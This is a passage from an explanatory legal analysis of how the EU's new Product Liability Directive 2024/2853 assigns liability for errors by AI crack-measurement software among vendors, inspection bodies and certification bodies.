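Under product liability law, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. The EU is replacing its 1985 rules with Directive 2024/2853. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, as the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. Under the text reproduced by Lexaris, this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The vendor in the six-week example therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model ran only on its own servers.

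Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists three other changes that matter for AI: duties to disclose evidence, presumptions that a product was defective, and liability that extends to updates. The first two would help someone injured by a cracked vessel, who would otherwise struggle to prove what was wrong with a neural network whose weights and test results only the vendor has. The third fits the example because the software measured cracks correctly until the vendor changed it.

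The claim would still be difficult. The vessel injured the person, and the software only misjudged a crack that somebody else had made. An inspector, a reviewer and a certificate also came between the software's error and the injury. The vendor could argue that its instructions told inspectors to measure every crack themselves, and that the accident happened because they didn't. The inspection body could reply that the vendor had advertised the software as a way to save the time those measurements take. A court would probably weigh these arguments according to what the vendor had promised and whether a careful inspector could have noticed an error of 0.6 mm.

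The directive probably doesn't reach a certification body in its ordinary work. This is an inference from the definition of a product, not a court ruling. A certification body sells an assessment, which is a service, and under the directive information is not a product. A wrong certificate therefore doesn't look like a defective product, even if AI drafted it. That could change if the body also sold its own inspection software, because it would then be a software producer.

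Retraining may cause a similar change of role. When someone other than the manufacturer substantially alters a product and puts it into service, liability can pass to them. An inspection body in Europe that retrained a model on site, as EPRI did, might become responsible for the model's new errors. Whether retraining counts as a substantial alteration would probably depend on how much it changed the model's performance.

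A certification body outside the directive could still face other claims. EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) confirms that injured people may still have claims under national law, such as those based on contract or fault. The Court of Justice said much the same about the 1985 rules in the Schmitt case. An injured person in the EU could therefore sue the vendor without proving fault, but would usually have to prove that the inspection or certification body was at fault.

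This difference could lead vendors to protect themselves through their contracts. They might forbid retraining, require customers to install every update, or require an inspector to confirm each depth so that the vendor can cite the confirmation later. An inspection body should read a confirmation clause as a promise that its inspectors will measure each crack themselves, and should give them time to do it. If the body can afford the software only because inspectors accept its depths with one click, it has taken on a responsibility it doesn't intend to fulfil.
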